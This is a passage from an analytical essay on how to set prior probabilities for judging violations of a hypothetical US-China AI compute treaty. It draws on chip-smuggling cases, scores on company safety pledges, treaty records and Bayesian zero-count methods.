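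A smaller case shows how much the size of a violation can depend on whether attempts are counted. Alan Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The company agreed to buy 7,032 chips, according to figures in Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Epoch AI, relying on the plea deal, counts only the 1,776 that probably reached China, so including attempted smuggling makes the case about four times as large.

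EconoTimes lists 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, and a court excluded key evidence in one of them. Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine more people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers entered China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million.

### A rate per chip is not a rate per state

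According to Epoch AI's methodology, Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. Dividing the estimated 466,000 smuggled chips by these 7 million gives a diversion rate of about 6.7%, with a range from 3.0% to 15.5%. The rate is approximate because the smuggling estimate includes some older chips and covers two more months than the shipment figures. Counting only the chips in alleged smuggling cases gives 2.2%.

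The 6.7% figure is the wrong prior for China in the example agreement. It is the chance that a chip picked at random from Nvidia's shipments ended up in China illegally, while the analyst needs the chance that a government breaks an agreement it has signed. If the analyst used 6.7% anyway, satellite images with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability of a violation to about 42%. That result would have no useful meaning, though it would look as credible as the ones from nuclear treaties.

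The chance that a particular chip is diverted can be far lower than the chance that at least one is. Suppose each of 100 chips independently had a 6.7% chance of diversion. The chance that smugglers diverted at least one would be 1 − 0.933^100, or about 99.9%. If a state counted as a violator whenever any smuggled chip reached its territory, China's violation rate would be one out of one. If only a broken promise counted, no rate could be calculated, because there was no promise to break.

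The rate per chip also depends heavily on a few large deals. Super Micro accounts for about 80,000 of the 157,000 alleged chips, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for another 50,000. Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed is zero to 50,000 because the evidence comes from journalists rather than an indictment. If auditors had stopped the Super Micro scheme at the start, the number of alleged chips would have fallen by about half, but only one fewer operation would have succeeded.

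Changes in the rules also change the rate of violations. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American limits and sold it legally in China until April 2025, when Washington began to require a license. A shipment that would have been legal in March could therefore have been smuggling in May. The restriction ended in July. In January 2026, Washington stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for some advanced chips and began to review applications case by case, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*. In November it announced license requirements for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

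Chinese customers may also rent chips in data centers abroad, which the export rules generally permit. A Chinese company that trained a very large model on rented chips in Malaysia would not be counted in the smuggling estimates, but it might well break the example agreement.

### More agents find more cases

Prosecutions and penalties are poor measures of smuggling because they also depend on how hard the government looks. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to its head (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). That is a twentyfold increase, while Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips less than doubled over the same two years, from 169,000 to 280,000. Some of the bureau's recent landmark cases also don't concern AI chips, such as a $95 million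 penalty on Cadence for illegally exporting chip design software.

The bureau has long had more work than it could handle. Its agents averaged 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* points out that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region central to chip smuggling. Kessler asked Congress to raise enforcement positions from 299 to 669. If smuggling stayed constant and each position produced as many cases as before, the larger staff would bring roughly 2.2 times as many cases.

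The bureau itself predicts that with more agents, "major cases will rise in number, scope, and consequence," as quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That is a reasonable argument for hiring them, but it also implies that the number of fines will depend on the budget. Stricter enforcement may eventually deter smugglers, so a later fall in cases would be ambiguous too.

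The example agreement would have the same problem. If its secretariat doubled its staff in the third year and then reported twice as many discrepancies, compliance might not have changed. An analyst would need the number of inspections as well as the number of discrepancies. Preferably, some inspections would be of sites chosen at random, because inspectors who follow up leads mostly visit places that already look suspicious.

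### What smuggling shows about a treaty partner

Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would not measure how often governments break their agreements, which is the main problem with using it as a prior. The United States imposed the export controls on its own, and China never promised to observe them. Epoch AI notes that selling the controlled chips isn't illegal inside China. The people accused of smuggling are private individuals, and several live in the United States. Liaw is an American citizen, and Hsu ran his company from Texas. If crimes by a country's residents counted as violations by its government, some of these cases would count against the United States, which imposed the controls.

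The counterargument is that smuggling on this scale is still evidence about China. It shows that China has hardware outside official channels and that networks exist to move it, and it suggests that officials tolerate the trade. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee that journalists had found eight smuggling networks by mid-2024, each with evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, goes further and describes a state-backed campaign. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank.

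The extra hardware matters for a treaty because an inventory based on Nvidia's sales records would miss smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, those chips could make up a third of China's computing power. A secret training run would then be harder to detect, so an inspection that found nothing should reassure the analyst less. But uncounted chips affect the detection probability much more than the prior. A government that intends to keep an agreement can have plenty of spare chips, and the United States has far more computing power than China without smuggling any.

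The smuggling networks matter mainly as a warning to inspectors. If auditors can record 2,107 servers in a warehouse full of copies, the secretariat would have to do more than count boxes and read serial numbers. Smugglers' other skills would be less useful to a government trying to hide a run, because smugglers bring chips into China and a secret run would use chips already there.

Official tolerance is the only part of the counterargument that concerns the government's willingness to cheat, and the evidence for it is mixed. Sellers advertise openly, so officials almost certainly know about the trade. But Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testified that companies smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips despite both American and Chinese restrictions. The Chinese government apparently prefers to build up its own chip industry even if that means shortages, and Lutnick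 told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not yet bought any of the chips that the United States had recently allowed. Mahmood's strongest evidence of state involvement is about other matters, such as a Google engineer who met Chinese intelligence officers and stole trade secrets.

A government's tolerance of chip smuggling is also weak evidence about whether it will keep its promises. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government that will later break the example agreement has a 95% chance of tolerating smuggling today, and one that will keep it has an 80% chance, since neither is obliged to enforce US export controls. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which would raise the 17% prior from the US-Soviet nuclear treaties only to about 20%. Proof that Chinese agencies had organized the deception of inspectors would justify a much higher ratio.

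A promise that Beijing did make would be a better test. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding against hacking for commercial gain. Lohn recalls the optimism of that time and says he hears less of it now. But he isn't sure that the understanding covered later intrusions, such as the theft of data on about half of all Americans from the credit agency Equifax. An analyst counting Chinese violations could therefore include this case only as a fraction of a violation, and the size of that fraction would be disputed.

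### Scoring the White House pledges

Company safety pledges, unlike chip export controls, involve promises by the companies themselves. Seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and label AI-generated images and sound.

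Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies using what they had published about themselves up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 22.9% and eleven scored zero.

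A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence of compliance, so the 46.7% left after subtracting the average from 100 is not a violation rate. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company could guard its weights well and have good reasons not to disclose how. Jones (2024), in *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?*, avoided this problem for one pledge by sending companies test reports of flaws to see whether their procedures worked. Google scored 20 out of 20 and IBM scored 5. This method is closer to an inspection, but it works only for pledges that an outsider can test.

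Some of the points companies did receive are just as doubtful. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labeling images and sound, although only eight develop models that produce them. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies and researchers also disagree about what counts as keeping a pledge. Meta says it fulfilled its promise to share information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for this under public reporting but not under information sharing, which they took to mean something beyond publication. Salesforce cites a program that pays outsiders to find security flaws, but the researchers gave it no credit because the company doesn't specify that the program covers its AI systems.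 No one has the authority to settle either dispute.

The seven original signers averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already matched the pledges. If so, this is the same kind of selection that complicates treaty records.

### One pledge, three scores

The number of companies that fall short of the pledge to share information depends on how its vague wording is read. Wang and colleagues scored several parts of the pledge separately, and any one of them could be taken as what the whole pledge requires. The last column uses the share of companies that fall short as the prior for the example agreement and updates it on the satellite images, as in the earlier tables.

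| Reading of the pledge | Companies that meet it | Share that fall short | Posterior after the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: the company gives a government information that is not public | 2 of 16 | 87.5% | about 99% |
| Middle: it belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | 56% | about 93% |
| Lenient: it belongs to any forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | 0% | 0% |

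Only OpenAI and Anthropic meet the strict reading, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. All 16 companies meet the lenient reading because they joined a consortium that the institute's parent agency set up. The researchers did not treat membership as sharing information with the government, since they found no evidence that companies disclosed anything confidential there. A more generous scorer could have accepted membership, which would have raised the strict count from 2 to 16 on the same evidence.

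Two members of the team scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores before discussing the rest. They worked from the same rubric and were not trying to defend or accuse anyone. American and Chinese officials reading a vague clause would probably agree less often.

The wording also affects which models the pledges cover. In July 2023 the commitments applied to models more powerful than any released at the time. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. A company that stayed behind the leaders had nothing to comply with under the July wording, but the September wording would include it in the denominator.

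### Seoul and the White House Accord

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further commitments on managing risks, accountability and transparency. The main public result is a set of safety frameworks, documents in which companies describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

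These scores rate the content of the promises, not whether companies kept them. Promises that score low can be easier to keep. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and a company that promises only to consider a pause can comply without ever pausing. A clean record under such a promise would be weak evidence of restraint, as it is under shallow arms treaties.

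Companies can also change their own pledges. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification. A state can withdraw from a treaty, but it normally can't rewrite one alone and remain a member in good standing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI laboratories themselves define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results.

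Laws may eventually produce a better record. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The 2026 White House Accord has no compliance record yet, but it could provide a small, countable one in 2027, because whether a company has hired an outside auditor by the December 31 deadline is much clearer than whether it "empowers" its safety team.

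### From companies to governments

The pledge record is a poor guide to whether a government would cheat deliberately. A company that neglects a voluntary promise may save money or gain on a competitor, and no rival state will respond by building weapons. The record also contains almost no evidence about China. No Chinese company signed the White House commitments, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that made commitments in Seoul.

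Companies' record on safety pledges is more relevant to violations that a government does not intend. Under the example agreement, private laboratories would carry out most American training runs, and the US government would rely on them to report those runs correctly. Suppose each of five American laboratories had an independent 5% chance per year (an invented figure) of failing to declare a run above the threshold. The chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23% a year, even if the US government were honest. A Chinese analyst who considered only the US government's intentions would miss this risk.

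The published scores can't supply the 5%, because they come from voluntary and mostly vague promises, whereas the agreement would legally require laboratories to keep tamper-evident records. The scores do suggest that a Chinese analyst should not assume the figure is zero.

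## Setting a prior from few or no cases

Suppose the example agreement has been in force for ten years and nobody has found a violation. With two parties, that is zero known violations in 20 party-years, a rate of 0%. This rate is no use as a prior, because a clean record suggests that the risk is low but does not mean that it is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses cases of this kind, such as an airline that has never had a fatality.

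### Three estimates from 20 clean party-years

The oldest way to estimate the chance p that a party violates the agreement in a given year is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century. It assumes that every value of p from 0 to 100% was equally probable before the record began. After n party-years without a violation, the estimate is 1/(n+2), as if the analyst had added one imaginary party-year with a violation and one without. For n = 20, it is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

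A second estimate uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 100%. It has the same effect as adding to the record half an imaginary year with a violation and half a year without one. After n years with no violations, the estimate is 0.5/(n+1), or about 2.4% for n = 20.

The third figure is an upper bound. If the yearly chance of a violation is p, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1−p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a clean record would be surprising if p were any higher. For n = 20, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The 2022 paper *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* derives a shortcut from the fact that the logarithm of 1−p is close to −p when p is small. Since the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For n = 20, it gives 15%.

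| Clean party-years | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 2 | 25% | 17% | 78% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 14% |
| 59 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 5% |

In the top row, both estimates are one half because both start by assuming that p averages one half. An analyst who applied Laplace's rule to an agreement signed yesterday would therefore get a prior of 50%, the same as if they had left the prior out. For the actual US-China understandings, Laplace's estimate would fall only to about 40%, even if all of their party-years so far counted.

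With 20 party-years, the estimates look close together. *What if we find nothing?* (2025), a study of how astronomers should interpret a search that finds no life, found that after about 20 failures, several starting assumptions all give a best estimate below about 5%. That may be close enough for planning a survey, but a compliance analyst then multiplies the odds by 10 to account for the satellite images, which turns the Jeffreys estimate into a posterior of about 20% and Laplace's into about 32%. Using the upper bound as the prior would give 62%.

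None of the standard priors is neutral. Winkler and colleagues examined a family of priors that statisticians call noninformative, which includes Laplace's and Jeffreys's. After 20 trials with no events, the upper end of the estimate ranged from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on which prior they chose. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that only two of the common priors, one of them Laplace's, agree with the rule of three.

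Whether the upper bound is a cautious prior depends on which mistake the analyst most wants to avoid. Winkler and colleagues describe Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. Using that "conservative" rate gave Casey less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the average estimate, which also drew on medical experts. In a compliance judgment, a high prior probability of violation reduces the risk of missing a violation but makes a false accusation more likely. The average is the right input to Bayes' rule, and the analyst can report the bound separately.

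### What the formulas leave out

Laplace's rule uses only the count of past outcomes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old objection that the rule gives a ten-year-old an 11 in 12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old an 81 in 82 chance. The older person gets better odds because the rule ignores what people know about age. An analyst also knows things about the two governments that the count omits, such as whether either is losing the race to build better models.

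The formulas also treat each party-year as a separate trial, but a government that has decided to cheat or to comply will probably stick to that decision the next year. If neither government ever reconsidered, ten years with two parties would amount to two trials, and the analyst should use the second row of the table, where Laplace's estimate is 25% and the upper bound is 78%. The effective number of trials is somewhere between 2 and 20, and narrowing that range requires knowing how often governments change their minds.

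Another flaw makes the estimates too high for some states. Under Laplace's assumption, the probability that a party will never violate the agreement is zero, however long its clean record. After 20 clean party-years, the rule gives only an even chance that the next 21 will also be clean. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces a remedy to the British geneticist, who in 1932 proposed giving "never" a probability of its own, for example one half, and applying Laplace's rule only to the other half. Each clean year then raises the probability of "never" and lowers the estimate of p.

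Under Haldane's rule the chance of a violation in the next party-year is 1/(n+2)², which is about 0.2% for n = 20. The chance that the next 21 party-years will be clean rises from 50% to almost 98%. With a prior of 0.2%, the satellite images would give a posterior of only 2%.

This rule suits a state with no interest in what a treaty forbids, like most members of the NPT. It is harder to defend for the United States or China, which could break the example agreement and might gain a lot by doing so. Haldane's rule, too, depends on a number that the record does not contain, the probability given to "never". An analyst who set it at 10% instead of 50% would estimate the chance of a violation in the next party-year at 1.4%, about seven times as high.

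An agreement can also be broken in more than one way. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi and colleagues, 2026) studies the largest probability among events that have never occurred. It starts from a rule of three adjusted for the number of kinds of event, which gives an upper bound of ln(M/0.05)/n, where M is the number of kinds and n is the number of observations. Suppose the agreement could be broken by an undeclared run, a false declaration, altered logs, hidden chips or a refusal of access. With these five kinds and 20 clean party-years, the bound on the most probable kind is 23%, compared with 15% if there were only one kind.

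### Violations that nobody would have found

The estimates so far assume that any violation would have been detected. Ecologists can't assume that they will detect every species present. *Survey techniques, detection probabilities, and the relative abundance of the carnivore guild* (2017), which used cameras to survey carnivores on a group of islands, notes that a species may go unobserved because it is absent or because the survey missed it.

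If d is the probability that a violation is detected in the year it happens, the chance that a party-year produces a known violation is p × d, and the chance of a clean record over n party-years is (1−pd)^n. The 14% bound therefore applies to p × d, and the bound on p is 14% divided by d.

Suppose a violation would produce a suspicious sighting 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, and that half of such sightings would lead to proof within the year. Then d is 0.3, the upper bound on p rises from 14% to about 46%, and Laplace's estimate rises from 4.5% to about 15%. With the same record of 20 party-years and no violations, the posterior after the satellite images would be 64% instead of 32%.

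When d falls to about 0.14, the bound reaches 100%, and the clean record can't rule out that both parties cheated every year. Inspectors caught a similar share of secret nuclear programs, one in seven, under the standard safeguards agreement, though that figure is not quite comparable because it covers whole programs that lasted for years. When d is zero, the record has no effect, and Laplace's estimate is one half however many years have passed.

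The value of d also depends on how a state would cheat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes tests of a program that searches satellite images for AI data centers. The program found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A large site needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd next to a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. A state that spread a run over many such sites could make d very low, at least for detection by satellite.

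The rule for zero counts also applies to these tests. No detections in four attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the chance of finding a small site, so the tests do not prove that small sites cannot be detected. Electricity records could provide a second, independent check, but *How to Catch a GPU* notes that utilities would have to cooperate and that a state could generate its own power.

An analyst cannot learn d, the chance that a violation is detected, from a clean record. If p is the chance of a violation per party-year, a p of 5% with a d of 0.2 and a p of 1% with a d of 1 both give a 1% chance of a known violation per party-year, so they fit any clean record equally well. Ecologists usually separate presence from detection by visiting the same site several times. If a fox appears on two of five visits, it was there all along, and the survey detects it about 40% of the time. *Revisiting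 resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (2015) defends a method that needs only one visit per site, but only under certain conditions on how detection and presence vary. Both methods need some sightings, so neither can estimate d from a clean record.

A discovered violation can make the rest of a record more informative. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that North Korea's case is partly a success for the NPT, because inspectors gathered and reported credible evidence of cheating. When a treaty's monitors catch a violation, it still counts against the treaty's members, but it also gives an analyst a reason to think that d is well above zero.

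When detection is low, it also takes longer to build a useful record. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a rule for how many clean trials are needed to conclude with 95% confidence that a rate is below a chosen level. For a level of 5%, 59 clean trials are needed. With two parties and one trial per party per year, that takes about 30 years if monitoring is perfect and about 100 years if the detection probability d is 0.3.

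### Combining unlike records

Since the agreement's own record would be of little use for decades, an analyst will probably want to combine the records of several older treaties. The earlier sections provide three counts, for example: 2 serious violations in 12 opportunities under the US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear treaties, 2 violators among the 8 Chemical Weapons Convention members that declared stockpiles, and 9 violators among 187 NPT members. These rates are per party over a treaty's life so far, not per year. The chip-smuggling figures are excluded because they do not count broken promises.

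The three records together contain 13 violations in 207 cases, or 6.3%. But 187 of those cases come from the NPT, which is probably the worst match of the three. To correct for this, we can multiply each record's violations and cases by a weight for how similar it is to an AI agreement. With weights of 1 for the nuclear treaties between rivals, 0.5 for the chemical convention and 0.05 for the NPT, the rate is 3.45 violations in 25.35 cases, or about 14%.

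These weights are hard to choose well. Raising the NPT's weight from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the result to 6.8%. At 0.5, the treaty supplies 85% of all the weighted cases, even though that weight seems to express only modest confidence in it. The NPT has this much influence more because it has many cases than because it resembles an AI agreement.

A hierarchical model handles size better. It assumes that each treaty has its own violation rate, that these rates vary around a shared average, and that the new agreement's rate is drawn from the same distribution. A treaty's observed rate can differ from the average because of luck or because its true rate is different. More cases from the same treaty reduce the effect of luck but not the true difference, so the NPT counts as only one treaty however many members it has.

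In a simple version of the model, the analyst averages the treaties' rates, giving a record with n cases a weight of n/(n+k), where k measures how alike the treaties are. If k is very large, the treaties have nearly the same rate, so the weights are proportional to the number of cases and the average is the 6.3% found by pooling all the cases. If k is close to zero, the treaties differ so much that each counts equally, and the result is 15.5%, the plain average of 17%, 25% and 4.8%.

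With a k of 10, the treaties' true rates typically lie about 10 percentage points from the shared average. The weights are then 0.55 for the nuclear treaties between rivals, 0.44 for the chemical convention and 0.95 for the NPT, and the weighted average is 12.8%. The analyst can still multiply these weights by a judgment about similarity, as in the third and fourth rows below.

| How the three records are combined | Prior | Posterior after the images |
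|---|---|---|
| All cases added together | 6.3% | 40% |
| Hierarchical, k = 10, all equally similar | 12.8% | 59% |
| The same, with similarity of 1 for rivals' nuclear treaties, 0.5 for chemical, 0.2 for the NPT | 16% | 66% |
| The same, with similarity of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 | 7.5% | 45% |
| Plain average of the three rates | 15.5% | 65% |

All five priors are between 6% and 17%, so the choice of weights matters less than the choice of a single reference class did. But some of the posteriors are above 50% and others are below it, so the choice of weights could still affect whether an official makes an accusation.

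The table also doesn't show how much the results depend on one government. Moscow is responsible for three of the four violations in the two smaller records. Without Moscow, the nuclear treaties between rivals have no violations in 6 cases and the chemical convention has 1 in 7. The second row's prior would then fall from 12.8% to about 6%. An analyst should test any pooled estimate this way, leaving out one state or one treaty at a time.

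An advantage of the hierarchical model is that the agreement's own record can gradually replace the borrowed ones. Winkler and colleagues explain that this kind of prior is equivalent to having already seen a number of cases. With k = 10 and an average of 12.8%, the analyst starts as if 1.28 out of 10 parties had violated the agreement. If the agreement ended and both parties had demonstrably complied, the estimate for a similar successor would be 1.28 out of 12, or about 11%.

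Engineers use similar methods for equipment that has never failed. Atwood (2014) finds that pooling data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results than a noninformative prior. But engineers usually have many more than three sets of similar equipment, and equipment failures are not deliberate, as treaty violations can be. Three treaties are too few to estimate k with any confidence, so the analyst must choose it by judgment or average over several values. Pooling also does not correct for undiscovered violations. If the three treaties' monitors missed half of the violators, all of these priors should be about twice as high.

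Another of Atwood's methods is to break a system into parts that have failure data. An analyst could separately estimate the chances that a government wants to exceed the threshold, that it has enough spare chips, and that it would choose secrecy over withdrawing from the agreement. Some of these, particularly the supply of chips, are easier to study than the overall chance of a violation. But the analyst would also have no record from which to estimate the government's willingness to cheat.

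### Reporting a range of priors

An analyst who can't defend a single prior can report several. In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's belief is a set of probabilities instead of one number, and Bayes' rule is applied to each probability in the set. For the example agreement, the set might run from 5%, roughly the rate for all NPT members, to 25%, the rate for chemical weapons members with declared stockpiles. The satellite images raise the range to 34–77%.

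Reporting that range is more honest than reporting a posterior of 59% without saying what it depends on. But the range has widened from 20 percentage points to 43, even though the analyst has learned something. Bayes' rule multiplies all the odds by the same factor, which spreads out low probabilities as they move toward the middle. More evidence eventually narrows the range again. With a combined likelihood ratio of 100, it is 84% to 97%.

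A range of priors can be too wide to help with a decision. An analyst who allows every prior between 0 and 100% will end up with every posterior between 0 and 100%, whatever the photographs show. Even priors from 2% to 50% leave the official with posteriors from 17% to 91%, which are compatible with both doing nothing and imposing sanctions. Analysts may also be tempted to widen a range because a wider one is harder to get wrong. The ends of the range need justifying, just as a single prior does. Someone who thinks 25% is too high as a best guess may also think it is too high as an upper limit.

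A range is useful when both ends lead to the same decision. If Washington would request a site visit at any probability above 20%, then 34% to 77% is precise enough, and there is no need to argue further about the prior. If it would make a public accusation only above 60%, the range is too wide to settle that decision.

### Reporting only the likelihood ratio

The analyst could also leave out the prior and report only that the satellite images are ten times as probable if China has violated the agreement as if it has not. Each reader would then combine this with their own prior. This is sensible in one respect, because the analyst knows about satellite images, while views about whether Beijing keeps its promises are partly political.

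Many readers would not know how to use a likelihood ratio. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) cites the pharmacologist David Colquhoun's view that very few people outside professional statistics are familiar with likelihood ratios. A minister who reads that the evidence is "ten times as probable" under a violation as under compliance may well think that a violation is ten times as probable as compliance, which is true only if the prior probability of a violation is 50%.

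The likelihood ratio also depends on priors. "Violation" covers several different acts, and the images are much more probable under some than others. Suppose such images would appear 96% of the time if a state built a secret site, but only 6% of the time if it committed the violation at a known data center or complied. If 60% of violators would build a secret site, the probability of the images given a violation is 60%, and the ratio is 10. If only 20% would, the probability is 24% and the ratio is 4. The share of violators who would build a secret site is itself a base rate, and no record exists for it.

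The analyst can at least give a limit on the ratio, which in this example can't exceed 96 divided by 6, or 16, even if every violator would build a secret site. Statisticians report similar limits when they don't want to commit to a prior, but Held and colleagues warn that the assumption behind such a limit can be unrealistic. A reader who saw only the 16 would overestimate how strong the photographs are as evidence.

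### The break-even prior

Bayes' rule can also run backward. Instead of choosing a prior and calculating the posterior, the analyst chooses the posterior that would justify a conclusion and calculates the prior it requires. Rearranging the odds form of the rule gives

break-even prior odds = required posterior odds / likelihood ratio.

Suppose an official wants to be 90% sure of a violation before accusing China. That is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing 9 by the images' likelihood ratio of 10 gives prior odds of 0.9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The images therefore justify the accusation only if the official already thought a violation was almost as likely as not.

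Held and colleagues trace this method to the British statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception in 1950. Believers and skeptics would never agree on a prior for it. But if someone guessed 20 random digits in a row correctly, the likelihood ratio would be 10^20, so anyone who still thought extrasensory perception improbable would need prior odds below 1 in 10^20. After three correct guesses, a skeptic would need prior odds below 1 in 1,000, which many people would find reasonable.

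The table gives the break-even prior for three levels of certainty.

| Likelihood ratio | More likely than not (50%) | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 10 | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

To find out whether the missing base rate matters, the analyst compares the break-even prior with the range of reasonable priors, here again 5% to 25%. With the images alone, the break-even prior for 90% is 47%, well above that range. Nobody who relies on these treaty records should then be 90% sure, so the analyst can report that the evidence is insufficient without settling on a prior. If several independent pieces of evidence raised the likelihood ratio to 1,000, the break-even prior would fall to 0.9%. Everyone in the range should then be more than 90% sure, so the missing base rate would not change the conclusion in this case either.

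With a standard of 90% and priors from 5% to 25%, the choice of prior changes the answer when the likelihood ratio is between 27 and 171. Below 27, even a prior of 25% is too low to support an accusation, and above 171, 5% is high enough. At a ratio of 100, for example, the break-even prior is 8%, so an analyst who starts from the NPT's 5% should not accuse China and one who starts from 25% should. When the ratio is between 27 and 171, the analyst should tell the official that the answer depends on the prior, and should look for more evidence before arguing about old treaties.

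The answer also depends on the standard of certainty. If a government only needs to think a violation more likely than not, perhaps to justify a private request for an explanation, the break-even prior with the images alone is 9%. That is inside the range, so whether the images justify a private inquiry is open to dispute, even though they clearly do not justify a public accusation.

The same calculation can be used to clear a state. In the earlier example, a search that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.43. If the official wants the probability of a violation to be below 5% after such a search, the prior has to be below 11%. An empty search would therefore be enough for an official who started from the NPT's rate for all members, but not for one who started from 17%, the rate for nuclear treaties between rivals.

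Some statisticians object that working backward lets people cheat by picking whatever prior produces the conclusion they want. An official determined to accuse China could adopt a prior of 47% after seeing that it was enough to reach 90%. But the same official could pick 50% at the start of an ordinary calculation, where it might attract less attention. If the break-even prior is published, readers can see the choice, and the official has to explain why 47% is reasonable when the probability seems much lower based on the treaty records. A more serious weakness is that the break-even prior depends on the likelihood ratio, which may also be disputed. If the images' ratio is 4 instead of 10, the prior needed to reach 90% rises from 47% to 69%.

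Good's method, which he called the device of imaginary results, can also help people discover their own priors. Before any images exist, an analyst could ask an official what evidence would convince them that a violation was more likely than not. Suppose the official says that one sighting with a likelihood ratio of 10 would not be enough, but that two independent ones would. The official's prior is then between about 1% and 9%, even if they would have refused to name a number.

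Judging whether a particular prior is plausible is often easier than producing one from nothing. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) similarly suggests that, when a record contains only zeros, the statistician ask an expert whether certain "borderline" or "equilibrium" priors are plausible. For the satellite images, the statistician would ask an expert on China whether the chance of an undeclared run could reasonably have been as high as 47% before anyone saw the building.

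## Expert judgment and the record of past intelligence assessments

Asking experts on China whether a prior of 47% is plausible is useful only if they have sound instincts about secret programs. There is some evidence on this, because governments have released many of their Cold War estimates of which countries were seeking nuclear weapons, and historians now know most of the right answers.

### Nuclear estimates in the Cold War

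Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, spent several years in archives comparing how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programs. He reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that US and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while West and East German estimates were wrong half the time. He also reported that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

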